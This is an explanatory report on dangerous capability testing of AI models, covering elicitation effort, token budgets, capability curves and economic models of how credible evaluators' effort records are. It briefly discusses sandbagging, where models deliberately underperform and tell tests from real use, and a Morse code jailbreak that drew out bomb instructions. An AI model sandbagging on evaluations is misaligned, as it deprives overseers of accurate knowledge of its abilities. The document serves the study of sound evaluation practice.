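# Verifiable records of elicitation effort in dangerous capability testing

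## Why a low score means little without a record of effort

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. The evaluator may be the developer's own team, an outside firm or a government institute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has one of the larger government teams. Some tests are sets of questions that software grades. Others give the model a task on a computer and check whether it finishes. Domain experts also probe models by hand, and the slowest studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

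When a model acts on its own, the basic unit is the run, which is one attempt by the model at one task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the runs in one set of hacking tests. The model worked inside an isolated Linux machine and had to find a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it solved the task. It had five tools: one to run Python code, one to use a command line, two to take compiled programs apart, and one to submit the flag. The run stopped when the model submitted the correct flag, when the record of its work grew longer than the text it could take in at once, or when it had used 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A cap on tokens is called a token budget.

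METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a protocol alongside its testing guidelines that lists decisions a score could govern: whether a developer may safely keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), use the model in-house, release it, or build a stronger one. The finding that lets a developer go ahead is usually a null result, meaning that the dangerous ability did not appear or stayed below a threshold. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) spells out the inference from such a result: evaluators could not make the model do well on the test tasks, so it probably lacks the dangerous ability, so it is safe to release. A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI published the weights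 of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and reported that even versions retrained for misuse did not reach its high-capability thresholds.

### What the evaluator does to the model

Elicitation is technical work done on or around a trained model to bring out the ability that the test measures. Its main forms are these:

- Prompting means rewording the instructions, for instance by telling the model to split a problem into steps.
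- Tools let the model do more than write text: run code, search the web, open files.
- A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in, so that it can try something, see what happened and try again.
- A larger token budget lets the model work for longer before the test cuts it off.
- Repeated attempts give it several chances at the same task.
- Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on selected examples, perhaps to teach it a tool or to stop it from refusing.

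UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Two evaluators who put different amounts of effort into eliciting the same model may therefore in effect be testing systems with quite different capabilities.

More elicitation effort does not always raise a score much, though. METR found that OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's score on a set of moderately easy tasks by 26 percentage points. METR then added better prompts, better tools and extra computation, which raised the score by another 8 points, a difference too small to rule out chance. This is one old model on one set of tasks, but it shows why nobody can assume that a low score conceals a high one.

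### Three explanations of a low score

A model may score low because it lacks the ability being tested, or because of under-elicitation, meaning that the evaluator measured less ability than the model would show under better elicitation. A reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

METR's guidelines distinguish "spurious" failures, which a small fix removes and which don't reflect the model's underlying ability, from "real" failures, which have no obvious fix. In one example of a spurious failure, a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the task instructions, so the model never learns what it should do. In another, the model submits an answer without checking it, with most of its budget unspent. A model that reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept has a real failure. Both kinds add zero to the score. METR acknowledged that this sorting rested on experience and that it had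 not yet tested the categories experimentally.

Token budgets create the same ambiguity even when nobody makes a mistake. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that passes 20% of some set of hacking tasks. If it tested this model with the smaller budget, it would release the model as planned, but testing with the larger budget on the same tasks would trigger the precautions. A reader who sees only "5%" cannot tell which side of the threshold the model belongs on. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* plots the score against the budget as a capability curve and treats any score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound.

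The remaining explanation is sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites findings by OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research that frontier models can tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. Ordinary extra effort may not help here. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that a test of behaviour alone sets no upper limit on an AI's ability unless the AI cooperates, because a capable AI can behave exactly like an incapable one. In that formal model, pushing the examinee harder does not raise the limit, but a more discerning evaluator can. Evaluators can also check their methods on models whose hidden abilities are already known.

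How much should a null result move an outsider, then? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate it. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure draws out harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model is not. A null result over n independent tries multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

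A single null result cuts the odds ninefold when q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, but leaves them unchanged when q₁ and q₀ are equal.

The same formula applies to effort. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having some ability, and assume that a model without the ability never passes, so q₀ is zero. A careless evaluator would find the ability, where it exists, one time in ten, so a null result lowers the probability that the model has it only to about 47%. A diligent evaluator would find it nine times in ten, and the same null result lowers the probability to about 9%. Both evaluators can truthfully publish the same sentence, "the model did not succeed". These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result's meaning depends on q₁, the chance of finding the ability where it exists. That chance depends on the evaluator as well as on the model, and outsiders cannot observe it directly. They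 can hope for an effort record, which is any recorded fact offered as evidence of how hard the evaluator tried.

Repeated runs add much evidence only if they are independent. If a broken tool makes every run fail, or the model deliberately underperforms every time, a hundred failures give little more information than one.

### Why the truth rarely arrives later

An evaluator who reports a null result may never find out whether it was right, even after the model is released. If a year passes without any attack that investigators trace to the model, the model may have been unable to help. But the safeguards on the public version may also have stopped the people who asked, or nobody with both the skill and the wish to cause harm may have tried. Somebody may also have succeeded and left no trace of the model's part in it. The public release doesn't repeat the experiment, since evaluators can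 have a version without safety training while the public, as Barnett and Thiergart describe the arrangement, gets only monitored access to the safer one.

Testing errors do sometimes come to light. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. That case shows a flaw in the model's refusals more than a hidden skill. Such discoveries can prove that a test missed something, but going without one for any length of time doesn't prove that the test missed nothing.

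METR suggested a way to create some of the missing feedback. The evaluators would state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Later, another team would try to do so, or someone would compare the model's eventual performance with the earlier projection. This is worth doing and produces a kind of track record, but the results come after the release decision, and a second team may also fail because it shares the first team's blind spots.

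For the decision itself, outsiders have to judge the evaluator on process. Kaur recounts a similar shift in medicine. Regulators once took the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they began to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question, with the plan registered in advance. A reader of a drug trial can now ask how many patients took part. A reader of a null result about an AI model needs a comparable way to judge the strength of the test. The number of test questions is not enough, because a thousand questions put to a badly set-up model are still a weak test.

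### Why evaluators may try too little

Even an honest evaluator can under-elicit a model. A success shows that the model can do the task, but after a failure someone has to decide whether to spend another week on it, and the usual reasons to stop are good ones.

A low score may first of all reflect limited money and time. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and around a month, and warned that even after some effort it is unclear whether much stronger capabilities would emerge under different circumstances. Tests before release often get less time. UK AISI sorts its own work into tiers. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and the institute says these give low confidence of having reached the model's most advanced abilities. Concerning or surprising results trigger the heavier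 tiers, in which people design elicitation for the particular model. This is a sensible way to ration scarce staff, but a low score in the lightest tier can mean that nobody runs the better tests. UK AISI lists false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question.

Testers may also have a reason to prefer low scores. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) observes that companies that test their own models have a commercial reason to release them, and attributes the problem to this incentive rather than to incompetent individuals. An outside firm that is paid by the developer and hopes for another contract presumably has a weaker form of the same incentive. This can affect results without anyone asking for a low score, because a high score leads to meetings, delays and a demand to double-check the result, while a low one is welcomed.

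Evaluators also have a legitimate scientific reason to limit elicitation, because repeatedly adjusting prompts and tools on the same tasks that produce the final score will overstate the model's ability. The standard remedy, which UK AISI uses, is to keep one set of tasks for elicitation and another for the score. When evaluators do this, fear of overstating the model's ability is a poor reason to stop early.

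### What elicitation effort does not cover

Elicitation effort means the resources and skilled work that go into elicitation, regardless of the score. It is easy to confuse with the quality of the test. Barnett and Thiergart separate the two, listing three assumptions that can each fail alone: that evaluators have thought of the relevant routes to harm, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. A stand-in task supports a null result only if a model that fails it must also fail the dangerous task. A team could spend a year getting a model's best possible performance on a computer security quiz and learn little about whether it can break into a hospital's network.

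Safeguard testing measures whether refusals and filters hold up when someone tries to get round them, while a capability evaluation measures what the model could do if they failed. The two overlap in practice because an evaluator may have to get past a refusal to see the skill behind it. If a model refuses every question, the test provides no evidence of what it knows.

A score reveals little about how much effort the testers made. A high score can take little effort, and it doesn't need proof of effort to be meaningful. If the model broke into the machine, and had not memorised the answer or guessed luckily, it can break into the machine. The meaning of a low score depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, states that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the model is a claim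 about a testing configuration.

### Whom the test stands in for

No evaluator can try everything, so evaluators need a standard for how much effort is enough. For misuse, the natural standard is the person who might misuse the model. If the worry is an inexperienced individual, UK AISI wants the prompts to reflect that inexperience, and suggests taking them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. An expert's prompts would not measure what a novice could get from the model. If the worry is a motivated and well-resourced group, the institute aims for more specialised elicitation. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most capable models, requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario.

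That is a demanding standard if taken literally. The same code's glossary describes one class of outside attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to a million euros for a single operation. The code does not name this group as the standard for elicitation, but if such a group is the concern, two weeks of automated tests do not simulate it. And if the attackers can obtain the weights, by theft or because the developer published them, they can also fine-tune the model, so a test without fine-tuning simulates a weaker attacker.

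Developers do not always show that their elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety policies partly on whether they justify this match. One framework got half marks because it listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as methods but never related them to what an attacker would be able to do.

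The effort a test needs to match also increases over time. A novice this year can download a scaffold that only specialists could have built last year, and token budgets that are too expensive for an individual now may become affordable as the price per token falls. A test that matched a novice's effort when the model was released can therefore come to understate what a novice could get from the same model.

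When a model might cause harm acting on its own, evaluators have no human actor to match. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators would then have to come close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and that it was unclear in 2024, when they wrote, how anyone could justify claiming to have done so.

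## What makes a record of effort credible

Economists have studied a version of this problem, which they call moral hazard, since the 1970s. A principal depends on an agent whose work it cannot watch. The principal sees only a result, which depends on luck as well as on the work, so the agent can do less than the principal wants and blame the luck. A regulator who reads a null result is in much the same position, with the evaluator as the agent. The regulator is worse off in one respect, because it often never learns whether the model has the ability being tested.

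The case for judging evaluators by their effort records rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot observe whether a null result was right, at least not in time to use the answer.
2. More elicitation effort finds more of the abilities that are there.
3. Effort leaves records, and those records vary with the effort.
4. A careless evaluator cannot easily produce the same records as a diligent one.

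An outsider who accepts all four claims should be more willing to believe a null result that comes with good records, but none of the claims is true without qualification.

### Hidden outcomes and the returns to effort

Outsiders sometimes learn that a null result was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how this could happen: a developer releases a model widely without much elicitation, someone discovers a new technique, and it becomes clear that the model was released without enough safeguards. If the same evaluator had cleared several such models, outsiders could judge its null results by its reputation, without needing its records. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which models how job applicants signal their productivity to employers, leaves reputation out because applicants are numerous and each applies too seldom to build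 one. That reason does not apply to AI evaluators, who are few and test one model after another.

An evaluator's reputation can support its results only if somebody later learns whether they were right. In Spence's job-market model, the employer finds out how productive a new worker is after hiring and corrects its beliefs before the next round. Readers of null results rarely get such corrections. Even when a miss comes to light, it is poor evidence of carelessness if exposing it took a technique that did not exist when the evaluator ran its tests. Outcomes therefore come too late and too rarely to replace examining the testing process. The exception is testing the evaluator on a model whose abilities somebody else already knows, which can show at any time whether the evaluator misses them.

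The trouble with the claim that more effort finds more is that the returns fall. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an AI agent that decides, unseen by its client, which language model to use and how many tokens to spend on a task. They write the quality of the output as

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−k(x − b))) for x ≥ b, and q(x) = 0 for x < b.

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k sets how quickly it gets there, and b is the "burn-in", the tokens a reasoning model uses before it gets any answers right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is one million tokens and that one million more bring the model to half of M. An evaluator who stops at 900,000 tokens sees a score of zero, however capable the model is. Stopping at 5 million tokens gives 94% of M, and stopping at 11 million gives 99.9%. Using another 40 million tokens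 would look impressive in a report but add almost nothing to the score.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to open-weight models answering mathematics and exam-style questions, and performance on long hacking tasks may flatten out only after many more tokens. But in their curve, extra tokens never raise the ceiling, M; only switching to a more capable language model does. An evaluator has to test the model it was given, but a better scaffold plausibly raises the ceiling in a similar way, and a log of tokens would not show how good the scaffold was.

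The amount of effort can be a very poor guide to its quality. One null result from the procedure in Kaur's example, which cuts the odds of danger ninefold, carries about as much evidence as 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts, if each prompt draws out harm from a dangerous model only one time in a thousand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that evaluators should supply more "quality-weighted" effort than an attacker would. It also questions whether this would be a good use of resources, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate, since there is always some further way to improve a model's score. Quality-weighted effort is the right quantity to measure, but evaluators can record hours much more easily than quality.

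### How far a record should move a reader

The informativeness of a record is how much more likely the record is from a diligent evaluator than from a careless one. Written out, it is a ratio of two probabilities:

P(record | diligent) / P(record | careless).

A ratio of 1 means that the record is worthless as evidence of effort, however long or expensive it is.

An example shows what the ratio does to a null result. Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that the model has some dangerous ability. If the ability is there, a diligent evaluator misses it 10% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time. If it is not there, both report a null result. Now imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 have the ability:

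- The diligent evaluator misses 20 of the 200 and correctly clears the other 800. Of its 820 null results, 20 are wrong, so the chance that the ability is there after a null result is about 2.4%.
- The careless evaluator misses 140. Of its 940 null results, 140 are wrong, which is about 14.9%.
- A reader who gives even odds on which kind of evaluator ran the test should expect 80 misses among 880 null results, or 9.1%.

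If the evaluator publishes a record that is three times as likely to come from a diligent evaluator as from a careless one, the odds that the evaluator is diligent go from even to three to one. The average chance of a miss then falls from 40% to 25%, and the chance that the ability is there falls to 5.9%. A record that anyone can copy leaves that last chance at 9.1%.

| Informativeness of the record | Chance that the evaluator is diligent, before the test result | Average chance of missing the ability | Chance that the ability is there after a null result |
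|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can copy it) | 50% | 40% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 16% | 3.8% |
| Only diligent evaluators can produce it | 100% | 10% | 2.4% |

Two records that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9 only if they are independent given the kind of evaluator. A token count and the bill for the same tokens are not independent, so together they provide about as much evidence as either one alone.

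A missing record is also evidence. If 90% of diligent evaluators would publish the record and 30% of careless ones would, a reader who finds no record should put the chance that the evaluator was diligent at 12.5% and the chance that the model has the ability at 13.5%. This inference is fair only if the evaluator was free to publish, since a diligent evaluator whose contract with the developer forbids publication would also leave no public record.

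Whether a drop from 9.1% to 5.9% matters depends on the stakes. In Kaur's decision rule, L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one needlessly. Release is the better choice only if the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to L. A probability of 9.1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 10, and 5.9% to odds of 1 to 16, so if L is 12, the record changes the decision from delay to release. If L is 100, no effort record can justify release, because the odds would still be 1 to 40 even if the evaluator was known with certainty to be diligent. The developer would need a test that misses dangerous models less often, or some other kind of evidence.

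All of these inputs are invented. Someone could measure the miss rates by testing evaluators on models with known abilities. It is harder to measure how informative a record is, because that would require knowing independently which evaluators had been diligent.

Economists have a precise result about when such a record is worth using at all. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered a principal who sees a payoff x that depends on the agent's hidden effort a and on chance. Should the agent's pay also depend on some further signal y? Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together when the effort is a. The signal is uninformative if, for every level of effort, this probability splits into two factors:

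f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a).

A signal y is informative if someone who already knows x can learn more about effort from y. Holmstrom proved that a contract using both x and y can make both parties better off than a contract using x alone if and only if y is informative. In one of his examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the person paying him can find out whether the part that failed was one he looks after, his pay should depend on that too.

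For an evaluator, the score is x and the effort record is y. In the example above, the null result alone is weak evidence about effort, because a careless evaluator reports one 94% of the time and a diligent evaluator 82% of the time. Seeing one lowers the probability that the evaluator was diligent only from 50% to about 47%, so a good record can add a lot. A record that only restates the score in more detail, however long, adds no information about effort in Holmstrom's sense.

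*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard this result as the most robust in the study of moral hazard. It covers any informative signal, however noisy, but only if the signal costs nothing to obtain and use, and Holmstrom points out that it does not establish how valuable the signal is. The agent in his model also chooses only how hard to work and can affect the signal only through that choice, whereas real evaluators can influence the record directly.

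### When people work for the record

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an agent who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Rewarding a measured task draws attention away from the others. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to favour the basic skills on the test over curiosity and creative thinking. They proved that when the job is worth nothing without an unmeasurable task, the best contract pays a fixed wage. Reading failed runs to find out what went wrong is a task of this kind, and an evaluator whom regulators judged by its number of runs would have a reason to read less and run more. The proof assumes that the agent willingly does some work without any reward for it, which is plausible for researchers who take pride in their tests but less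 so for a company that would prefer a low score. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom described his earlier models as narrowly focused on pay for performance.

Something similar has already happened with token counts, though in ordinary office work rather than safety testing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a Meta employee had built an internal leaderboard ranking roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used, and that the total passed 60 trillion in 30 days. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder. Amazon told its staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway. A July article in Fortune (2026) reports that employees at such companies used AI just to climb the rankings, and that the companies soon scrapped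 the tracking. The employees really used the tokens, so the count stopped tracking useful work without anyone falsifying it.

This is Goodhart's law, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines for compliance as the tendency of people to optimise a metric once it becomes a target and neglect the outcome behind it. It is the most serious objection to the premise that records track effort, because it means that how informative a record is can change. A token count might have a ratio of 3 while nobody asks for it, since the evaluators who use many tokens are mostly those who are trying hard. Once regulators or customers reward large counts, the ratio drifts towards 1. Spence's employers would notice the change because their new hires would disappoint them, but readers of null results get no such correction and may go on believing 5.9% when the right figure has gone back up to 9.1%.

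Sreenivas and Larson describe the same distortion in the market for AI agents. An agent whose client pays by the token has a reason to be verbose, to overthink simple problems, or to use a cheaper model than the client supposes. They propose paying the agent a share of the value of its output, which works because the client can see how good the output is. This approach does not work for a null result, because the reader cannot see how good the result is.

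### What a fake would cost

The cost of faking is the money and skilled time a careless evaluator must spend to produce the same record as a diligent one. Spence's model shows why expense alone does not make a record credible.

Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change at some cost, from indices, which they cannot change at will, such as age. Education is his main example of a signal. Suppose there are two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A level of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level of education y*, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping partway, so everyone chooses either none or exactly y*:

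- The less productive worker stays out if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- The more productive worker gets the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

For any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive group gets the education, and the employer's guess is right. This happens even though the education in the example doesn't make anyone more productive.

If education instead costs y for both groups, the less productive worker still stays out only if y* > 1, but the more productive worker now gets the education only if y* < 1. No requirement satisfies both conditions, and raising it only changes the outcome from everyone getting the education to nobody getting it. Spence therefore holds that a lasting signal must cost less for the people it is supposed to pick out.

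Token counts don't meet this condition, because a billion tokens cost a careless evaluator as much as a diligent one. If a reputation for diligence is worth the price, both will buy them. Spence says in a footnote that any other returns people get from the signal should be counted too. A diligent evaluator also wants to know the answer, so it may be willing to buy more tokens. That probably makes token counts somewhat informative when they aren't rewarded, but the evaluators differ in motive, not cost, and a large enough reward would outweigh that difference.

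Proof of how many tokens an evaluator used is still useful. If a test needs at least 10 million tokens per run to get past the burn-in, then evidence that the evaluator used only 200,000 is enough to dismiss its null result. But when an evaluator used enough tokens, a reader cannot tell from the count whether it used them well or ran a broken scaffold.

An analysis of why the model failed comes much closer to meeting Spence's condition. A team that has read its failed runs can write down what went wrong in an afternoon, but a careless team must either do the reading, and so stop being careless, or make something up. Making up an analysis has become easier now that language models write fluent technical prose, so the careful team keeps its advantage only as long as someone can compare the analysis with the runs.

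Signalling can also be wasteful. If the two groups in Spence's example are equally large and employers ignore education, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With signalling, the less productive group earns 1 and the more productive group keeps 2 − y*/2, which is below 1.5 because y* is above 1. Everyone is worse off, although no individual is acting irrationally. Evaluators who bought tokens purely for show could similarly waste money on computing that nobody needed, leaving less for engineers. Records that diligent evaluators produce anyway, as a by-product of their work, avoid this waste.

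### Who can check the record

So far, every record in the example has been true. Suppose that 90% of diligent evaluators can honestly show some record and only 30% of careless ones can, which gives the ratio of 3. If half of the remaining careless evaluators invent a record and nobody can tell, 65% of careless evaluators will show one. The ratio falls to about 1.4, and the chance that the model has the ability after a null result rises from 5.9% to 8.1%. A record that nobody can check loses most of its value in this case, even though most of the evaluators who show it are honest.

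A record is verifiable if someone other than the evaluator can confirm that it is true. Economists who study contracts call something observable if the parties to a deal can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider. The usual reason this difference matters, given by Moore and Hart (1988) in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, is that parties often cannot describe circumstances in enough detail for a court to verify later which ones occurred, so their contracts have gaps. In Holmstrom's model, both parties see the signal and can therefore write it into the contract, and the question of convincing a court does not come up.

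People close to the work can see much of what makes elicitation good, but outsiders cannot verify it. A developer that hires an outside firm and works beside it for three weeks may know that the firm sent its two least experienced people and that they went home early. The developer cannot easily prove this to a regulator, and it has no reason to try if the test conveniently found no dangerous capability. Colleagues can likewise recognise a prompt engineer's skill, but a court could not. Token logs are easy to confirm for anyone who has the server records, but they are weak evidence of skill. This weakens the premise that records are hard to fake, because the facts outsiders can confirm most easily tend to be quantities, which a careless evaluator can increase by spending more money.

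Whether a record can be verified also depends on who has access to it. Only the developer and those it lets in can check a log on the developer's servers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research finding that developers decide who can access their models and in what form, and that access limited to asking questions and reading answers is too little for many rigorous audits. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats. When the developer is also the evaluator, as it often is, the party with the strongest interest in a null result holds all the evidence about how hard it tried. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by defining auditing to require that outsiders have deep, secure access to non-public information.

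Such access would not require checking everything. Holmstrom noted that a principal can save money by investigating an agent's effort only when the outcome is bad enough, or only at random, and that either method still yields an informative signal. For dangerous capability evaluations, the trigger would be a null result, since a success already shows that the model has the capability. Holmstrom also observed that if an investigation reveals the agent's effort exactly and the penalty for shirking is heavy enough, even a very small chance of investigation will keep the agent working. Investigators can't measure an evaluator's effort exactly, so the chance would have to be larger. Still, a rule requiring full inspection of a few null results each year, chosen after publication, would make it much riskier to invent a record.

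## Token budgets and computing cost

Computing use is the easiest part of elicitation to report, because the software that runs the model counts tokens automatically and the company hosting the model bills for them. A report may give the tokens per run, the total tokens across all runs, or the money spent, which is roughly the total multiplied by the price per token. A report that gives only the token budget does not show how many tokens the model used.

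All of these figures measure test-time compute, the computing that a finished model uses while it works on a task. They don't include training compute, which the developer used earlier to build the model. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train can still be tested on a budget of a few cents per question.

### What a token count includes

Most of the tokens in a long run are text that the model reads again and again. A language model keeps no memory of its own between turns, so the scaffold sends it the record of the run so far each time it has to choose a next step. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to that record, then after n turns the model has read a total of

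2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. That is about 2.5 million after 50 turns and 10 million after 100, so twice as many steps use four times as many tokens. Real logs show the same imbalance. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed 3.1 million calls to coding agents at the software company JetBrains, and the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as came back. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing software bugs, 96% of the input was text that the provider had stored from an earlier call.

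Token counts from different tests are hard to compare. Some published limits cover only the tokens a model writes, while others include everything it reads. Counts also depend on the scaffold. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interface had no setting for getting several candidate answers from one call, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per run, its highest until then, to compensate for this and not out of extra diligence. Token use also varies by model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same programming tasks.

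### Capability curves and lower bounds

A single score at a single budget hides whether the model had run out of ideas or only out of tokens. A capability curve separates these cases. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, build one from the moment at which each run succeeds. If run i first solves its task after κᵢ tokens, its own curve is

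Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the capability curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose an evaluator makes five runs with a cap of 50 million tokens, and they succeed after 3 million, 8 million and 30 million tokens, with two never succeeding. The curve stands at 20% from 3 million tokens, 40% from 8 million and 60% from 30 million. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million would have reported 40%. Even the 60% is only a lower bound, because the two unsolved runs might have succeeded at 60 million tokens, or never.

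An evaluator who has done the long runs can plot success rate against token budget for every budget up to the cap, as long as they recorded the token count at which each success came. Publishing the curve then takes almost no extra work.

Curves made in this way can differ from the results of separate tests at smaller budgets, because a model that knows its remaining budget may pace itself and would hurry if it had less. METR counts a run as a failure until the model submits its answer, and some of its curves jump just before the cap, when the scaffold reminds the model to submit. METR attributed the jump to the reminder and judged that the models were unlikely to gain from more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that such a jump implies the model was still making progress while the curve looked flat. METR and Ord can both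 be right, but a flat stretch before a jump may not mean that the model had stopped making progress.

Someone also has to decide what counts as flat. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

They treat growth as weak if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. Their larger set of hacking tests has 71 tasks with five runs each, so each success adds 0.28 points. A curve therefore counts as a plateau if it has one success in the second half of the budget, but as still rising if it has two. They present the threshold as a descriptive convention, which is sensible, but readers would learn more from the number of late successes than from the word "plateau".

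### What larger budgets uncovered

According to UK AISI, extra budget rarely changed results on hacking tasks until late 2025, because many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. To test whether this still held, UK AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests on frontier models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In their results, published in March 2026, larger budgets helped older models and helped newer ones more. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

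The success rates UK AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the token budget. In its hypothetical example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 35.4% would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and reaching 40.8% would take 200 million. The institute warned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and that the plateaus could shift with more runs.

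In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, who work at or with UK AISI, extended the question beyond hacking. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of tasks, with five runs per task that gave feedback on whether each answer was right and five that did not. They added existing data from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The table shows how much the average score on the five sets they ran rose between the largest budget that other evaluators typically use and the study's larger budget.

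| Task set | Upper end of typical budgets | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, output only | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
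| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, output only | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied by 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath subset had only 12 tasks. None of the five sets measures a dangerous capability, but the hacking data are consistent with the large gains, since all ten models the institute tested on the 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

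The institute's longer test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Budgets also change estimates of how fast models are improving. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When UK AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 to 14 hours. The trend in horizons for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper.

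The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that the longest task in the set was 12 hours and that only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, it reached 14 hours by extrapolating beyond the tasks it had tested. In May it also wrote that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates became too high for it to calculate horizons.

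The institute had kept that cap so that results for new and old models would be comparable, and it stated that the cap understates what models can do. A low budget can therefore be justified, as long as nobody uses the resulting score to argue that a model is safe, since the model might do better with more tokens. For example, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six long tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt once the institute removed the cap.

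### Where more tokens add little

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Written biology questions are probably closer to HealthBench than to hacking in this respect. If so, a budget that is much too small for a hacking test could be adequate for a biology questionnaire.

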